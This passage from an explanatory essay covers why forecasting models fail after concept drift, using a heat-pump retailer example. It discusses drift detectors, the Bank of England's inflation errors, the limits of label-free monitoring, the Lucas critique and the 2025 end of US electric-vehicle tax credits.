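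Sales also understate demand when a product sells out. Suppose a competitor closes and demand for the retailer's heat pumps rises to 1,300 a week. The retailer has stocked 1,000 to match its forecast, so it sells 1,000 and records an error of zero. This can continue indefinitely, and refitting the model to these sales would only reproduce the old forecast. Statisticians call such sales figures *censored* because they give only a lower limit for demand.

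A shortage can also produce a false alarm. If the forecast is 1,000 heat pumps and a late delivery leaves the retailer with only 700 to sell, the error is −300, the same as after the subsidy ended, although demand has not fallen. The retailer needs its stock records to tell a shortage from a fall in demand. It can then leave out the weeks when stock ran out, or treat sales in those weeks as a minimum estimate of demand.

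### Retraining after an alarm

Companies often respond to an alarm by retraining the model. *Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) compared retraining after an alarm with monthly retraining at the Dutch bank ING, whose models forecast processor and memory use on its servers two weeks ahead. The data were 16 series from eight machines, covering about nine months of 2023.

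The bank's rules on extracting model output excluded detectors that use forecast errors. The detector used instead, FEDD, compares features of each series' recent values, such as variance, skewness and autocorrelation, with the same features from an earlier period. It still has to wait for outcomes, because the series is also the quantity being forecast.

Retraining after alarms reduced the number of retrainings by 50 to 67%. Compared with monthly retraining, accuracy was better for seven series, the same for one and worse for eight. Most differences were small, and on average the error was about 0.8% higher. The error rose most, by 19.2%, for memory use on a machine with short, sudden changes. FEDD pauses after each alarm until it has collected a new reference period, which is probably why it missed a large change on this machine. The first retraining after an alarm also had too little data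 from the new conditions.

Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues conclude that retraining after alarms saves effort and loses little accuracy except when changes are short and sudden. But retraining less often may lose little accuracy however the dates are chosen. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that models that each forecast many products were as accurate or more accurate when retrained less often. To show that the alarms came at good times to retrain, the ING study would have had to compare them with a fixed schedule of equally few retrainings.

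DriftGuard's results look much stronger. Alam and colleagues report that it detected 97.8% of drifts, after an average of 4.2 days. DriftGuard combines four detectors and raises an alarm when at least three agree. The first compares recent errors with earlier ones, the second is a CUSUM of the errors, the third is a neural network trained to recognise the normal pattern of errors, and the fourth tests the inputs. An error monitor on its own detected 92% of drifts and took 12 days.

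However, the researchers simulated the drifts by altering real sales data from the US retailer Walmart for a random 20% of products, starting on a chosen day. In one scenario they abruptly cut demand by 20%, and in another they tripled its variability. They could therefore measure the detection delay exactly, which is rarely possible with real drifts because their start dates are usually unknown. But each simulated change began on a single day and followed a simple formula that the researchers chose.

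DriftGuard also has to wait for outcomes. Three of its four detectors need forecast errors, and an alarm takes three votes, so at least two must come from those detectors. Walmart's figures are daily, so 4.2 days cover about four of them. The heat-pump retailer's figures are weekly, so the same number takes four weeks, plus another week to compile the last one.

### The Bank of England's inflation errors

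In August 2021, the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% late that year and then return gradually to the 2% target. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the typical error one year ahead rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25.

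Forecasts of inflation in the current quarter remained accurate, with a typical error of 0.2 points compared with 0.1 before the pandemic. These errors are available soonest, but a monitor that used only them would have given little sign of how inaccurate the longer-range forecasts were. The first two-year-ahead error from the August 2021 forecast was not available until 2023.

In 2023, the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review the Bank's forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) reported outdated software and poorly maintained models. He also criticised staff and policymakers for producing each forecast by making small changes to the previous one, and for using their own judgement to cover up problems with the models. He warned that these practices could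 make them slower to recognise structural changes in the economy.

A judgemental adjustment, a person's change to a model's forecast, can keep the published error small while the model gets worse. To detect this, an institution has to keep the forecast made before the adjustment and score it separately. In his review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Bernanke recommended that staff highlight large errors and their sources, and regularly examine any forecast that depends heavily on judgement. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) welcomed his review and wrote that its diplomatic language exposed deep-seated failings at the Bank.

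Other forecasters would probably have done no better. Bernanke found that accuracy had fallen by a similar amount at other central banks and among other UK forecasters. Coroneo compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with two simple benchmarks, one that repeats the latest inflation rate and one that extrapolates from recent rates. The Bank was generally more accurate in 2019–23, but whether the difference was statistically significant depended on how heavily she penalised large errors, and she had only 20 quarters of data. A survey of about 30 professional forecasters gave nearly the same forecasts as the Bank.

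The Bank of England's own evaluation reached a similar result for 2015–25. When forecasting inflation one year ahead, a model that uses only past inflation had a typical error about 20% larger than the Bank's, but there was no difference at two and three years. For unemployment, a model that uses only past unemployment was more accurate than the Bank's forecasts up to a year ahead. The Bank attributes this partly to the government's pandemic job-support scheme, because the forecasts took the scheme's end date as given and the government repeatedly changed it.

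Comparisons like these help distinguish a failing model from a period that is hard to forecast, because a shock such as a war affects every forecaster. But they cannot show that a model still describes the economy correctly, since all forecasters can go wrong together if a relationship changes and nobody notices.

Abiry and colleagues tried to separate these causes in the 2026 evaluation. The Bank's forecasts use assumed future values for inputs such as energy prices, interest rates and government spending. They took the August 2021 forecast, replaced the assumed values with the actual ones, and reran it with the latest version of the Bank's main model. The resulting change in the forecast is the part of the error due to wrong assumptions.

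Wrong assumptions accounted for 5.7 points of the 8.2-point forecast error for inflation in late 2022, leaving 2.5 points unexplained. Energy prices contributed 3.9 points, prices in the rest of the world 1.9, and the exchange rate 0.4, while the other assumptions offset about half a point. The Bank's staff attribute about 2 points of the peak error to import costs feeding into UK prices more strongly and quickly than the Bank normally assumes in its models. The energy assumption was a wrong input, but the stronger effect of import costs is concept drift, because the same rise in costs led to more inflation than before.

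Wrong assumptions explain little of the later errors. Two-year-ahead inflation forecasts made since August 2021 were too low by nearly 2 percentage points on average, even though energy prices fell faster than the forecasts made from late 2021 to August 2022 had assumed. The Bank of England gives two likely reasons. Higher inflation led workers to expect more inflation and seek larger pay rises, which pushed prices up further. Workers may also have become less willing to accept a fall in real pay, and this change could last.

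These explanations came from economists' knowledge of the labour market and from other models. The fluctuation test showed only that wage forecasts had gone from too high to too low. Policymakers used such explanations in 2023 and 2024 to raise their forecasts of wages and inflation, which reduced the errors.

The split between assumptions and other causes is also less certain than its reporting to decimal places implies. It depends on the model, and the version used here includes improvements the Bank made after the energy shock. In this model, demand plays only a small role in post-pandemic inflation, whereas other research finds a large one. The explanations for the later errors rest on few observations, as only five three-year-ahead errors are available since August 2021.

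The heat-pump retailer could split its week 1 error in the same way, by rerunning the forecast with the actual price and temperature. Both were as expected, so the forecast would still be 1,000 and all 300 units of the error would remain unexplained. This would rule out the price and the weather as causes but would not identify the subsidy.

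## Why some changes leave no trace before outcomes arrive

Once the sales figure for week 1 arrives, the retailer can see that its forecast was 300 units too high. Until then, no monitor can detect from the model's own data that the subsidy has ended. The proof compares a world in which the subsidy ends with one in which it continues.

### Two worlds with the same data

In world A, the subsidy stays in force. In world B, it ends at the start of week 1 and average weekly sales fall from 1,000 to 700. The two worlds are otherwise alike. Temperatures follow the same patterns, the retailer sets prices the same way, and buyers behave identically through week 0.

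1. A monitor is a rule that turns the data observed so far into an alarm or no alarm.
2. Before the first sales figure from week 1 arrives, the inputs have the same joint distribution in both worlds.
3. The forecasts add nothing, because the model calculates them from the inputs. The outcomes received so far add nothing either, because they all date from before the change.
4. A rule applied to data with the same distribution raises an alarm equally often.

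An alarm is false in world A and correct in world B, so

power = P_B(alarm) = P_A(alarm) = false alarm rate

A monitor that raises false alarms 5% of the time will also raise an alarm 5% of the time when the subsidy ends, by chance. The retailer can increase that rate only by accepting more false alarms.

The argument does not depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a range check. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar proof and notes that the proof also covers randomized rules, since a rule can draw the same random numbers in both worlds. Collecting more inputs does not help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a distribution that is the same in both worlds. Guarantees without outcomes are still possible if the analyst makes an assumption that rules out worlds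 like B.

In practice, the step most likely to fail is the one about the inputs, because a real change often leaves some trace in them. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, gives a version of the argument that allows for this. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two worlds' data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the data always reveal which world they came from. Sanderink proves that a monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its power and its share of correct silences, cannot exceed (1 + δ)/2. Rearranged, this is

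power ≤ false alarm rate + δ

If δ is 0.1, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate has at most a 15% chance of detecting the change. The limit also holds for monitors that accumulate evidence over time, such as CUSUM, with δ measured over the whole sequence. A trace that is too faint to detect in one week may therefore become detectable over many. δ is zero only if the combinations of inputs stay the same, as well as each input separately. Moving the retailer's discounts from cold weeks to mild ones would therefore raise δ above zero.

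Experiments agree with the theory, although some could hardly have produced any other result. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept drift changed none of the label-free measures in either of the two fields tested. This confirms that the software works as intended, but it is not independent evidence for the theory, because pure concept drift leaves the inputs unchanged by definition.

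Sanderink's test on images compared two kinds of change, using a score that combined a model's estimates of its own errors over 10,000 small photographs. The score separated changed from unchanged data well when the photographs had been corrupted, with an AUROC of 0.955 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the AUROC was exactly 0.5 when only the correct labels had changed.

### Limits that remain when outcomes arrive

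With outcomes, the retailer can tell world A from world B. But *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) shows that detecting concept drift is still hard in general. A universal detector is one that gives the right answer with high probability for any kind of data, as long as it has enough data. Universal detectors exist for changes in P(x) and in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, but not for changes in P(y|x), even when every outcome is available.

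A detector has to separate the effect of time from the effect of the inputs. Suppose a retailer sold 1,000 heat pumps in a week that averaged 4.1 degrees and 700 in a later week that averaged 4.2 degrees. Buyers may have changed, or sales may always have dropped sharply between 4.1 and 4.2 degrees and the retailer had never had a week at 4.2 before. The second explanation is absurd only because people know that demand doesn't respond to temperature so abruptly. A test needs a similar assumption to rule it out. Hinder and colleagues mention normally distributed data as a case where tests exist.

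This problem arises mainly when the inputs have shifted too. If P(x) is stable, any change in the joint distribution must come from P(y|x), so a detector for joint changes is enough to catch it.

Hinder and colleagues also prove that a model's error rate can stay the same despite concept drift and can rise without it. The rate stays the same if a classifier used to misjudge one tenth of cases and now misjudges a different tenth. It can rise without drift if the inputs move into a region that the model fits badly, like the retailer's freezing weeks.

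One study used data streams built to contain one change in P(y|x) and several changes in the inputs alone. It reports F1 scores for eight combinations of model and error-based detector on six datasets. One dataset was very easy. On the other five, only two of the 40 scores were above 0.5, mainly because of false alarms. Many of the detectors raised alarms even in stretches where nothing had changed.

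### Estimates based on confidence

Some methods estimate a model's error before any outcomes arrive. Such a *label-free performance estimate* must rely on an assumption in place of the missing outcomes, even though it appears to be an exception to the two-worlds argument.

Some methods use the confidence score that a classifier gives with each answer. The simplest estimates the fall in accuracy as equal to the fall in average confidence between old and new data. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) calls this method Difference of Confidence.

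Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, instead estimate the error rate using a threshold on the classifier's confidence. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of old cases that it did not train on. The analyst finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fall below, say 70%. If 25% of new cases fall below 70%, the estimated error rate is 25%. The method assumes that a threshold that gives the right error rate on old data will also do so on new data. On a range of image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

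But Garg and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every kind of change. Without assumptions about the model, its accuracy on new data can be identified only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the change together determine the new P(y|x). Someone who knew P(y|x) could build the best possible model, so estimating a model's error is in general as hard as finding the best one.

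Two kinds of change can produce the same inputs but different error rates. In an invented clinic, half the patients have flu. Of those with flu, 90% have a fever, compared with 30% of the others. A model that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever is wrong 20% of the time. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 75%.

| Explanation | What stays the same | Patients with flu | Model's error rate |
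|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | Chance of flu, given fever or no fever | 59% | 22% |
| Label shift | Chance of fever, given flu or no flu | 75% | 15% |

The clinic's records are identical under both explanations until the test results come back, although the model has become less accurate under one and more accurate under the other. If the model's confidence was accurate on the old data, Difference of Confidence gives an error rate of 22% in both cases. Staff who knew about a flu epidemic would have a reason to prefer the other figure.

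Leest and colleagues point out that most of these methods assume that P(y|x), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, has not changed. According to *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), one alternative requires the analyst to know how common each outcome now is, and another assumes that inputs are independent of each other among cases with the same outcome.

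Suppose the heat-pump retailer used a classifier to predict whether weekly sales will exceed 900. In a normal week, it predicts yes with 89% confidence and is right 89% of the time. After the subsidy ends, the inputs are the same, so it makes the same prediction with the same confidence, but it is now right less than 1% of the time. Any accuracy estimate that uses only the classifier's confidence will fail to detect this drop.

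### Estimates based on disagreement

Other methods compare the predictions of several models. Models trained on different parts of the same data tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where they have to extrapolate.

For ordinary linear regression, the link between disagreement and error is exact enough to write down. Suppose an analyst fits a model f to n records and a second model f′ to n′ separate records from the same source. In large samples,

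E[(f(x) − y)²] ≈ E[(f(x) − f′(x))²] / (1 + n/n′) + v

where v is the variance of the outcome around its true average, which no model can predict. The squared disagreement contains the estimation errors of both models, but only one of them affects the accuracy of f. With samples of equal size, the formula therefore halves it.

Suppose the retailer's two models have equal samples, their forecasts typically differ by 20 heat pumps, and v is 6,200. Adding half of 20², or 200, to v gives an average squared error of 6,400. Its square root, the *root-mean-square error*, is 80. In a freezing week the forecasts might differ by 100, and the estimate would rise to about 106, giving the retailer a useful warning before the sales figures arrive.

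When the subsidy ends, the estimated error stays at 80. Both models were trained on weeks with the subsidy, so they still forecast about 1,000 and still differ by about 20. The actual root-mean-square error rises to √(80² + 300²), or about 310, because it now includes a constant 300 units of over-forecasting. The theorem is sound, but it assumes that new outcomes follow the relationship that produced the training data.

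*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a monitor for classifiers and one of the newer methods that use disagreement in more elaborate ways. The analyst trains a neural network whose last layer produces a distribution of plausible answers for each case, then calibrates the monitor on batches of cases from the original population. For each batch, the program draws many alternative sets of answers, calculates how often each set contradicts the model's main answers, and records the highest rate. After deployment, it does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the highest rate is higher than, say, 90% of the rates recorded during calibration.

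Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where the model was known to do worse on the new data: heart patients from different hospitals, a new collection of photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows the share of batches of 10 and 50 cases that triggered an alarm. Detectron is an earlier method that retrains models to disagree, and the classifier test checks only for differences between old and new inputs.

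| Method | Heart patients (10 / 50) | Photographs (10 / 50) | Tissue slides (10 / 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Classifier test | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |

D3M's results were usually close to Detectron's, and unlike Detectron, it does not need the training data after deployment. But its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50 heart patients.

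D3M also did well on hospital records, where the model predicted which patients would die within 14 days. D3M raised few alarms in later years, when the model remained accurate. When a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, its accuracy fell, and both D3M and the other methods raised the alarm.

The proof that disagreement indicates a loss of accuracy assumes that the correct answer for any given input is the same in training and deployment. This is reasonable for tissue slides, because a change in the law doesn't alter how a tumour looks, but it is false for sales after a subsidy ends, when the same inputs lead to different sales.

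A monitor called CALD has the same blind spot, and its guarantee explains why. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, designed it for pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. CALD adjusts part of the model so that its answers change on new cases but stay correct on a set of old ones. If this is unusually easy, the new cases are probably unlike the old ones, and CALD raises an alarm.

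On 14 datasets, CALD detected harmful shifts as well as or better than 15 other methods, and it raised fewer false alarms on harmless shifts. The main comparison somewhat overstates its performance, because the researchers used known shifts to choose a setting for each dataset. When settings are fixed in advance, CALD's false alarm rate provably stays at about the chosen level, such as 5%, whenever the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. That condition also holds when only P(y|x) has changed, so at a 5% level CALD can detect pure concept drift at most about 5% of the time.

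### Most real changes affect some input

One objection to the two-worlds argument is that its second world is artificial, because real events rarely change only one thing. An input monitor may well detect a side effect. For this reason, *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) recommends using input shift as an early indicator of concept drift when outcomes are late.

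*Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* (Cloudera Fast Forward Labs, 2021) describes a model that the grocery delivery company Instacart used to predict which products would be in stock. The model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% when customers began stockpiling during the pandemic. Monitoring the order data would probably have detected this change, because stockpiling affects what people order. But the paper warns that monitoring inputs misses changes that do not appear in them and raises alarms for harmless shifts.

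The end of the subsidy might leave such a trace. If customers hurry to buy before the deadline, sales rise in the last weeks of the subsidy, and the retailer sees the first of those figures before week 1. A monitor could then raise an alarm in time, but the data would show rising demand. Because the model uses past sales as an input, it would raise its forecasts just before sales fell, and retraining it on the surge could make the error worse. Only someone who knew about the deadline would take the surge as a sign that sales were about to fall.

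A real change can also ruin a model while leaving traces in its inputs that are too faint to use. Sanderink studied a model that ranked up to 100 US stocks with exposure to AI by their expected returns. The correlation between its 90-day rankings and actual returns fell to about −0.07 in 2021 and to about zero in 2024, and standard measures of market volatility gave no warning. The model's error estimates, combined across all the stocks, distinguished bad days from good ones with an AUROC of only about 0.55. This was a simulation on historical data for one small group of stocks, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

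The objection therefore holds for many changes, but it may not hold for the next one. The power of an input monitor depends on δ, which nobody can measure before the change happens.

### The outcomes arrive in the end

The change is also hidden only temporarily, because the retailer's inputs include past sales. The first figure of 700 arrives after two weeks, but by then the retailer has already issued five wrong forecasts. In other settings, the delay can be much longer. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs notes that credit-card fraud may take several months to come to light. When a bank turns away loan applicants, it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

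Sometimes an analyst can shorten the wait by scoring a forecast before its period ends. Sanderink did this with forecasts of 20-day returns, comparing the forecast rankings with the returns so far. On a set of breakdowns defined without these early scores, the monitor raised an alarm a median of 25 trading days sooner than a slow moving average of completed forecasts. Early scoring can save at most 20 days, so at least five of the 25 must come from the moving average being slow. The retailer could do something similar if its tills reported daily sales, because by the middle of week 1 it would have several days of low sales to use as partial outcomes.

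*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that combines a small number of true outcomes with many predicted ones. Suppose a model flags abusive messages. A second model labels 100,000 recent messages, and by those labels the first model's error rate is 5%. People then check 200 messages. In this sample, the error rate is again 5% by the second model's labels, but the true rate is 12%. To correct this bias, the method adds the 7-point difference to the estimate for all the messages, which gives 12%. Including the predicted outcomes makes this estimate less noisy than one based on the 200 checks alone.

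Checking by hand works for messages because the correct answer already exists, though it can be expensive. Cloudera Fast Forward Labs quotes an estimate that checking 0.5% of Twitter's 500 million daily tweets would cost $50,000 a day. The retailer can't check its forecast this way at any price, because the sales figure for a future week does not exist yet.

### Adding the missing variable

If a model misses a change because it lacks a variable, an analyst can add that variable. A report by Cloudera Fast Forward Labs describes a clothing shop whose customer moves from the tropics to Alaska. The customer now needs warm clothes instead of light ones, and the report classifies this as concept drift with no change in the inputs. But it also lists the customer's location as an input. If the shop has the new address, the inputs do change, and a monitor can detect that.

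The retailer could also add a column that records whether the subsidy is in force. Every past value would be 1 and the value for week 1 would be 0, so even a range check would raise an alarm. The law fixed the date in advance, so the retailer could fill in the column up to twelve weeks ahead. For this one change, the objection succeeds completely, because worlds A and B no longer have the same inputs.

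Detecting the change does not correct the forecast, because the model has no data from weeks without the subsidy. The retailer also has to know before the subsidy ends that it matters. If an analyst adds the column after reading about the new law, the column records a change that the analyst has already detected.

The two-worlds argument also applies to the enlarged model. Suppose the subsidy stays in force but a competitor opens across the road in week 1. The new column still holds a 1 and the price and weather are as usual, so the monitor again has the same data as it would without the competitor. The retailer could add a column for competitors too, but then the next change might be a shortage of installers or a newspaper story about noisy heat pumps.

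## How policy changes escape a model

A column for the subsidy tells the retailer when the subsidy ends, but not how far sales will fall. Write the retailer's weekly sales as

sales = a + b·x + c·s

Here x stands for inputs such as price and temperature, measured as differences from their usual values, and b is their effect. The indicator s is 1 while the state pays the subsidy and 0 otherwise, so c is the number of sales the subsidy adds. In the example, a is 700 and c is 300.

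Because s was 1 in every week of the training data, the equation reduces to

sales = (a + c) + b·x

The data determine the sum a + c, which is 1,000, but not how it divides. Setting a to 700 and c to 300 fits the past exactly as well as 1,000 and 0, or 400 and 600. Another ten years of subsidised weeks would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not narrow the possible values of c.

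Regression software usually drops a column that never varies, and a decision tree cannot split records on it. Either way, the model behaves as if c were zero, so when s becomes 0 it still forecasts 1,000, and every forecast is wrong by 300. A neural network may give the column a weight that depends on the network's random starting values. Its forecast then changes by an arbitrary amount when the subsidy ends.

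### Estimating an effect that the data do not contain

The retailer has to get c from somewhere else. Suppose the subsidy was 1,500 per heat pump.

A policy that never varied at home may have varied abroad. Suppose a neighbouring country ended a similar subsidy two years ago and sales there fell by 35% over the next year, while they fell by 5% in a comparable country that kept its subsidy. The difference, 30 percentage points, is the estimated effect of ending the subsidy, which would mean a loss of 300 of the retailer's 1,000 sales. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that sales in the two countries would have moved in parallel if both had kept their subsidies. Applying the estimate to the retailer also assumes that its customers would respond in the same proportion as foreign ones, which is doubtful if, for example, gas heating is much cheaper at home.

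Using an earlier reform in the same country avoids the need to compare countries. Suppose that, before the training data begin, the state cut the subsidy from 2,000 to 1,500 and weekly sales fell by 80. That is 16 sales per 100 of subsidy, so removing the remaining 1,500 would reduce weekly sales by 240. This calculation assumes that the effect is proportional to the amount and that today's buyers resemble the earlier ones. If many households can only just afford a heat pump with the present subsidy, sales will fall by more than 240.

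The retailer can also treat the subsidy as a price cut. It knows that each 100 off the usual price adds 20 sales, so a rise of 1,500 in what buyers pay should reduce sales by 15 × 20 = 300. For this to hold, buyers must respond to a state payment as they do to a discount, even if the payment comes months later and requires a form. The list price must not change. The linear relationship between price and sales must also hold far outside the data, because prices have varied with a standard deviation of 300 and the change is five times that.

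Even the lowest of these estimates would reduce the model's error from 300 a week to 60. Real estimates will often be further apart than these invented ones, but using a rough value for c is usually better than leaving it at zero.

### The Lucas critique

Another weakness of the price method is that it can overstate the effect of a permanent price change. The retailer measured its customers' response during discounts that lasted a week or two. Some customers would have bought the next month anyway and came early to catch the discount. If they accounted for half of the extra sales, a permanent price rise of 1,500 would reduce sales by only 150 a week.

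How buyers respond to today's price therefore depends on what they expect the price to be later. The US economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), built a general objection on this point, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Economists at the time compared policies by changing the policy inputs of a large statistical model and keeping its estimated coefficients fixed. Lucas replied that the coefficients summarise the decisions of firms and households, which depend on the policy they expect. A change in policy therefore changes the coefficients too. In symbols, the economy follows

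y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), ε_t)

where y is the state of the economy, x contains policy and other outside influences, and ε is chance. The coefficients θ depend on λ, which describes the rule that the government follows. A new rule acts through x and also through θ, but the standard method included only the first effect.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for business investment gives an idea of the size. A machine costs 100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the interest rate is 14%. Take a credit that refunds 10% of the price. One year's use of the machine costs the purchase price plus interest, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year. That value depends on what a new machine will cost buyers by then. (The table leaves out taxes on profits.)

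| Policy that firms expect | Price now | Price plus interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never a credit | 100 | 114.0 | 85.0 | 29.0 |
| Permanent credit | 90 | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| Credit this year, none next year | 90 | 102.6 | 85.0 | 17.6 |
| No credit this year, credit next year | 100 | 114.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 |

A permanent credit lowers the yearly cost by 2.9. If the credit is repeatedly introduced and withdrawn, each introduction lowers the cost by 19.9, from 37.5 to 17.6. In Lucas's model, firms' desired stock of machines changes in proportion to this cost, so the temporary credit has about seven times the effect of the permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, he calculated a ratio of about 4.5. He added that the ratios would probably be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

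A model with the credit rate as an input has the same value, 10%, for the permanent credit and the temporary one. The last row of the table also applies to heat pumps. If customers expect the next government to restore the subsidy, some will wait for it, and sales will fall further than if the subsidy had ended permanently. So c has no fixed value for the retailer to measure, because it depends on what customers expect the government to do. Lucas thought that the effect of a US investment credit introduced in 1962 might be impossible to assess accurately, because the credit was so new that an analyst would have to infer what rule firms believed the government was following.

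### The dispute over its practical importance

Lucas wrote that his conclusion was "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, because behaviour mostly adapts slowly and forecasters were already correcting for the changes. When an equation had forecast too high for several periods, they lowered its constant by the average error. Lowering the constant by 300 completely corrects the retailer's forecasts, but the retailer needs the first sales figures to do this. Lucas gave an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge as an exception. It immediately changes how people spend, so even short-term forecasts go wrong. The end of a subsidy on a fixed date is similarly abrupt.

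Keynesian economists, whose models were Lucas's main target, questioned how much the critique explained. They tested whether policy changes had shifted the estimated relationships, and they generally attributed the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s to other causes. Failing to find a shift is weak evidence that none occurred. The retailer would need about 700 weeks of forecast errors to notice that its customers had become half as sensitive to price, and many economic series have only four observations a year.

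Economists who accepted the critique turned to *structural models*, which describe people's decisions. The analyst estimates quantities that the policy should not change, such as tastes and production methods, and uses them to calculate what people would choose under the new policy. A structural model of heat-pump buyers could give different forecasts for a subsidy that has ended permanently and one that may return. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* proposes a way to adapt existing models so that people's expectations respond to the policy being simulated, and applies it to different rates of money growth in two models of the US economy.

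The analyst still has to say what people believe. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that this strategy is itself open to Lucas's objection. People who form sensible expectations know that governments sometimes change their rules, and an analyst ignores this knowledge by treating a new rule as a complete surprise that everyone then believes will last. Grossman proposes also modelling how governments choose policies.

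A forecaster who sees outcomes promptly and often can correct the model's constant, so much of this dispute makes little practical difference to them. It matters to the retailer because five weeks of orders depend on a guess about what buyers believe.

### When buyers know the date

Customers who hurry to buy before the subsidy ends cause what economists call an *announcement effect*. After the deadline, sales fall below their new normal level, because some of the people who would have bought later already have a heat pump. When a government announces a new subsidy, buyers wait for it, so sales fall before it starts and then rise above their new normal level.

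Suppose 1,200 customers bring their purchases forward. Weekly sales rise to 1,300 in the last four weeks of the subsidy, drop to 550 for eight weeks and then settle at 700. The first figures from the rush are 300 units above forecast, and the CUSUM raises an alarm when the second of these figures arrives, at the end of week −1. The alarm comes a week before the subsidy ends, but it signals a rise in sales, and the lasting change is a fall.

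| Weeks | Actual weekly sales | Forecast if nobody reacts | Forecast if the retailer reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 0 | 1,300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 to 2 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 to 5 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

If a retailer raises its forecasts to 1,300, it over-forecasts by a total of 3,150 heat pumps in weeks 1 to 5, compared with 2,250 if it ignores the alarm.

The slump is misleading too. An analyst who refits the model to weeks 1 to 8 will put the subsidy's effect at 450 and under-forecast by 150 a week from week 9. Adding up sales over both the rush and the slump avoids this error, because early purchases only move sales from one week to another, and the total for weeks −3 to 8 is 9,600 with or without them. But nobody knows in advance how long a slump will last.

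### The US electric-vehicle tax credit

The end of the US tax credits for electric vehicles followed this pattern. President Trump signed the law on 4 July 2025, and the credits ended for vehicles acquired after 30 September, according to the IRS's *FAQs for modification of sections 25C, 25D, 25E, 30C, 30D, 45L, 45W* (2025). Buyers of new cars, who could claim up to $7,500, had 88 days' notice.

Cox Automotive, which supplies data on the US car market, publishes quarterly estimates of electric-vehicle sales. The table's 2025 figures come from Cox Automotive's third-quarter report (2025) and electrive's *EV sales in the US plummet* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Cox Automotive (2026), InsideEVs' *U.S. EV Sales Rebound To Their Highest Level* (2026) and AutoSpies' *The Tesla Numbers Are In* (2026).

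| Quarter | Electric vehicles sold | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 310,839 | −6.3% |
| July–September 2025 | 438,487 | +29.6% |
| October–December 2025 | 234,171 | −36% |
| January–March 2026 | 216,399 | −27% |
| April–June 2026 | 247,226 | −20.5% |
| July–September 2026 | 262,649 | −39.5% |

The drop from the previous month was larger. CleanTechnica's *US Plugin Vehicle Sales Dropped 27% Year Over Year In October* (2025) quotes Argonne National Laboratory's counts of 147,801 fully electric vehicles sold in September and 74,897 in October, a fall of 49%.

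A simple model that repeats the latest quarter's sales would have been 128,000 too low for the third quarter of 2025. Updated with that quarter's record figure, it would have been 204,000 too high for the fourth. If it had kept the second-quarter figure, its fourth-quarter error would have been only 77,000. A model that repeats sales from the same quarter of the previous year would have forecast another record for the third quarter of 2026. Its large error would have looked like a new collapse, although sales were recovering.

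Market analysts expected the rush and the slump. On 14 July, ten days after the signing, Cox Automotive's *Q2 EV Sales Dip During Record First Half* (2025) reported that sales were about to spike before the credit expired, and Cox analyst Stephanie Valdez Streaty predicted a probable record followed by a collapse. On 1 August, S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. auto sales expected to post modest gains in July* (2025) forecast that the electric share would rise until September and be much lower afterwards.

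The size of each movement was harder to predict. In July, Cox Automotive expected sales for the whole of 2025 to match those of 2024, which implied second-half sales about 3% higher than they turned out to be. Errors in the split between the third and fourth quarters cancel in that half-year total. On 25 September, with five days of the quarter left, Cox Automotive (2025) forecast 410,000 sales for the third quarter, and the outcome was 7% higher. The level at which the market would settle was even harder to predict. In its report on the fourth quarter, Cox Automotive (2026) expected electric vehicles to take nearly 8% of the market in 2026, but by its own estimates their share stayed below 6.5% in each of the first three quarters of that year.

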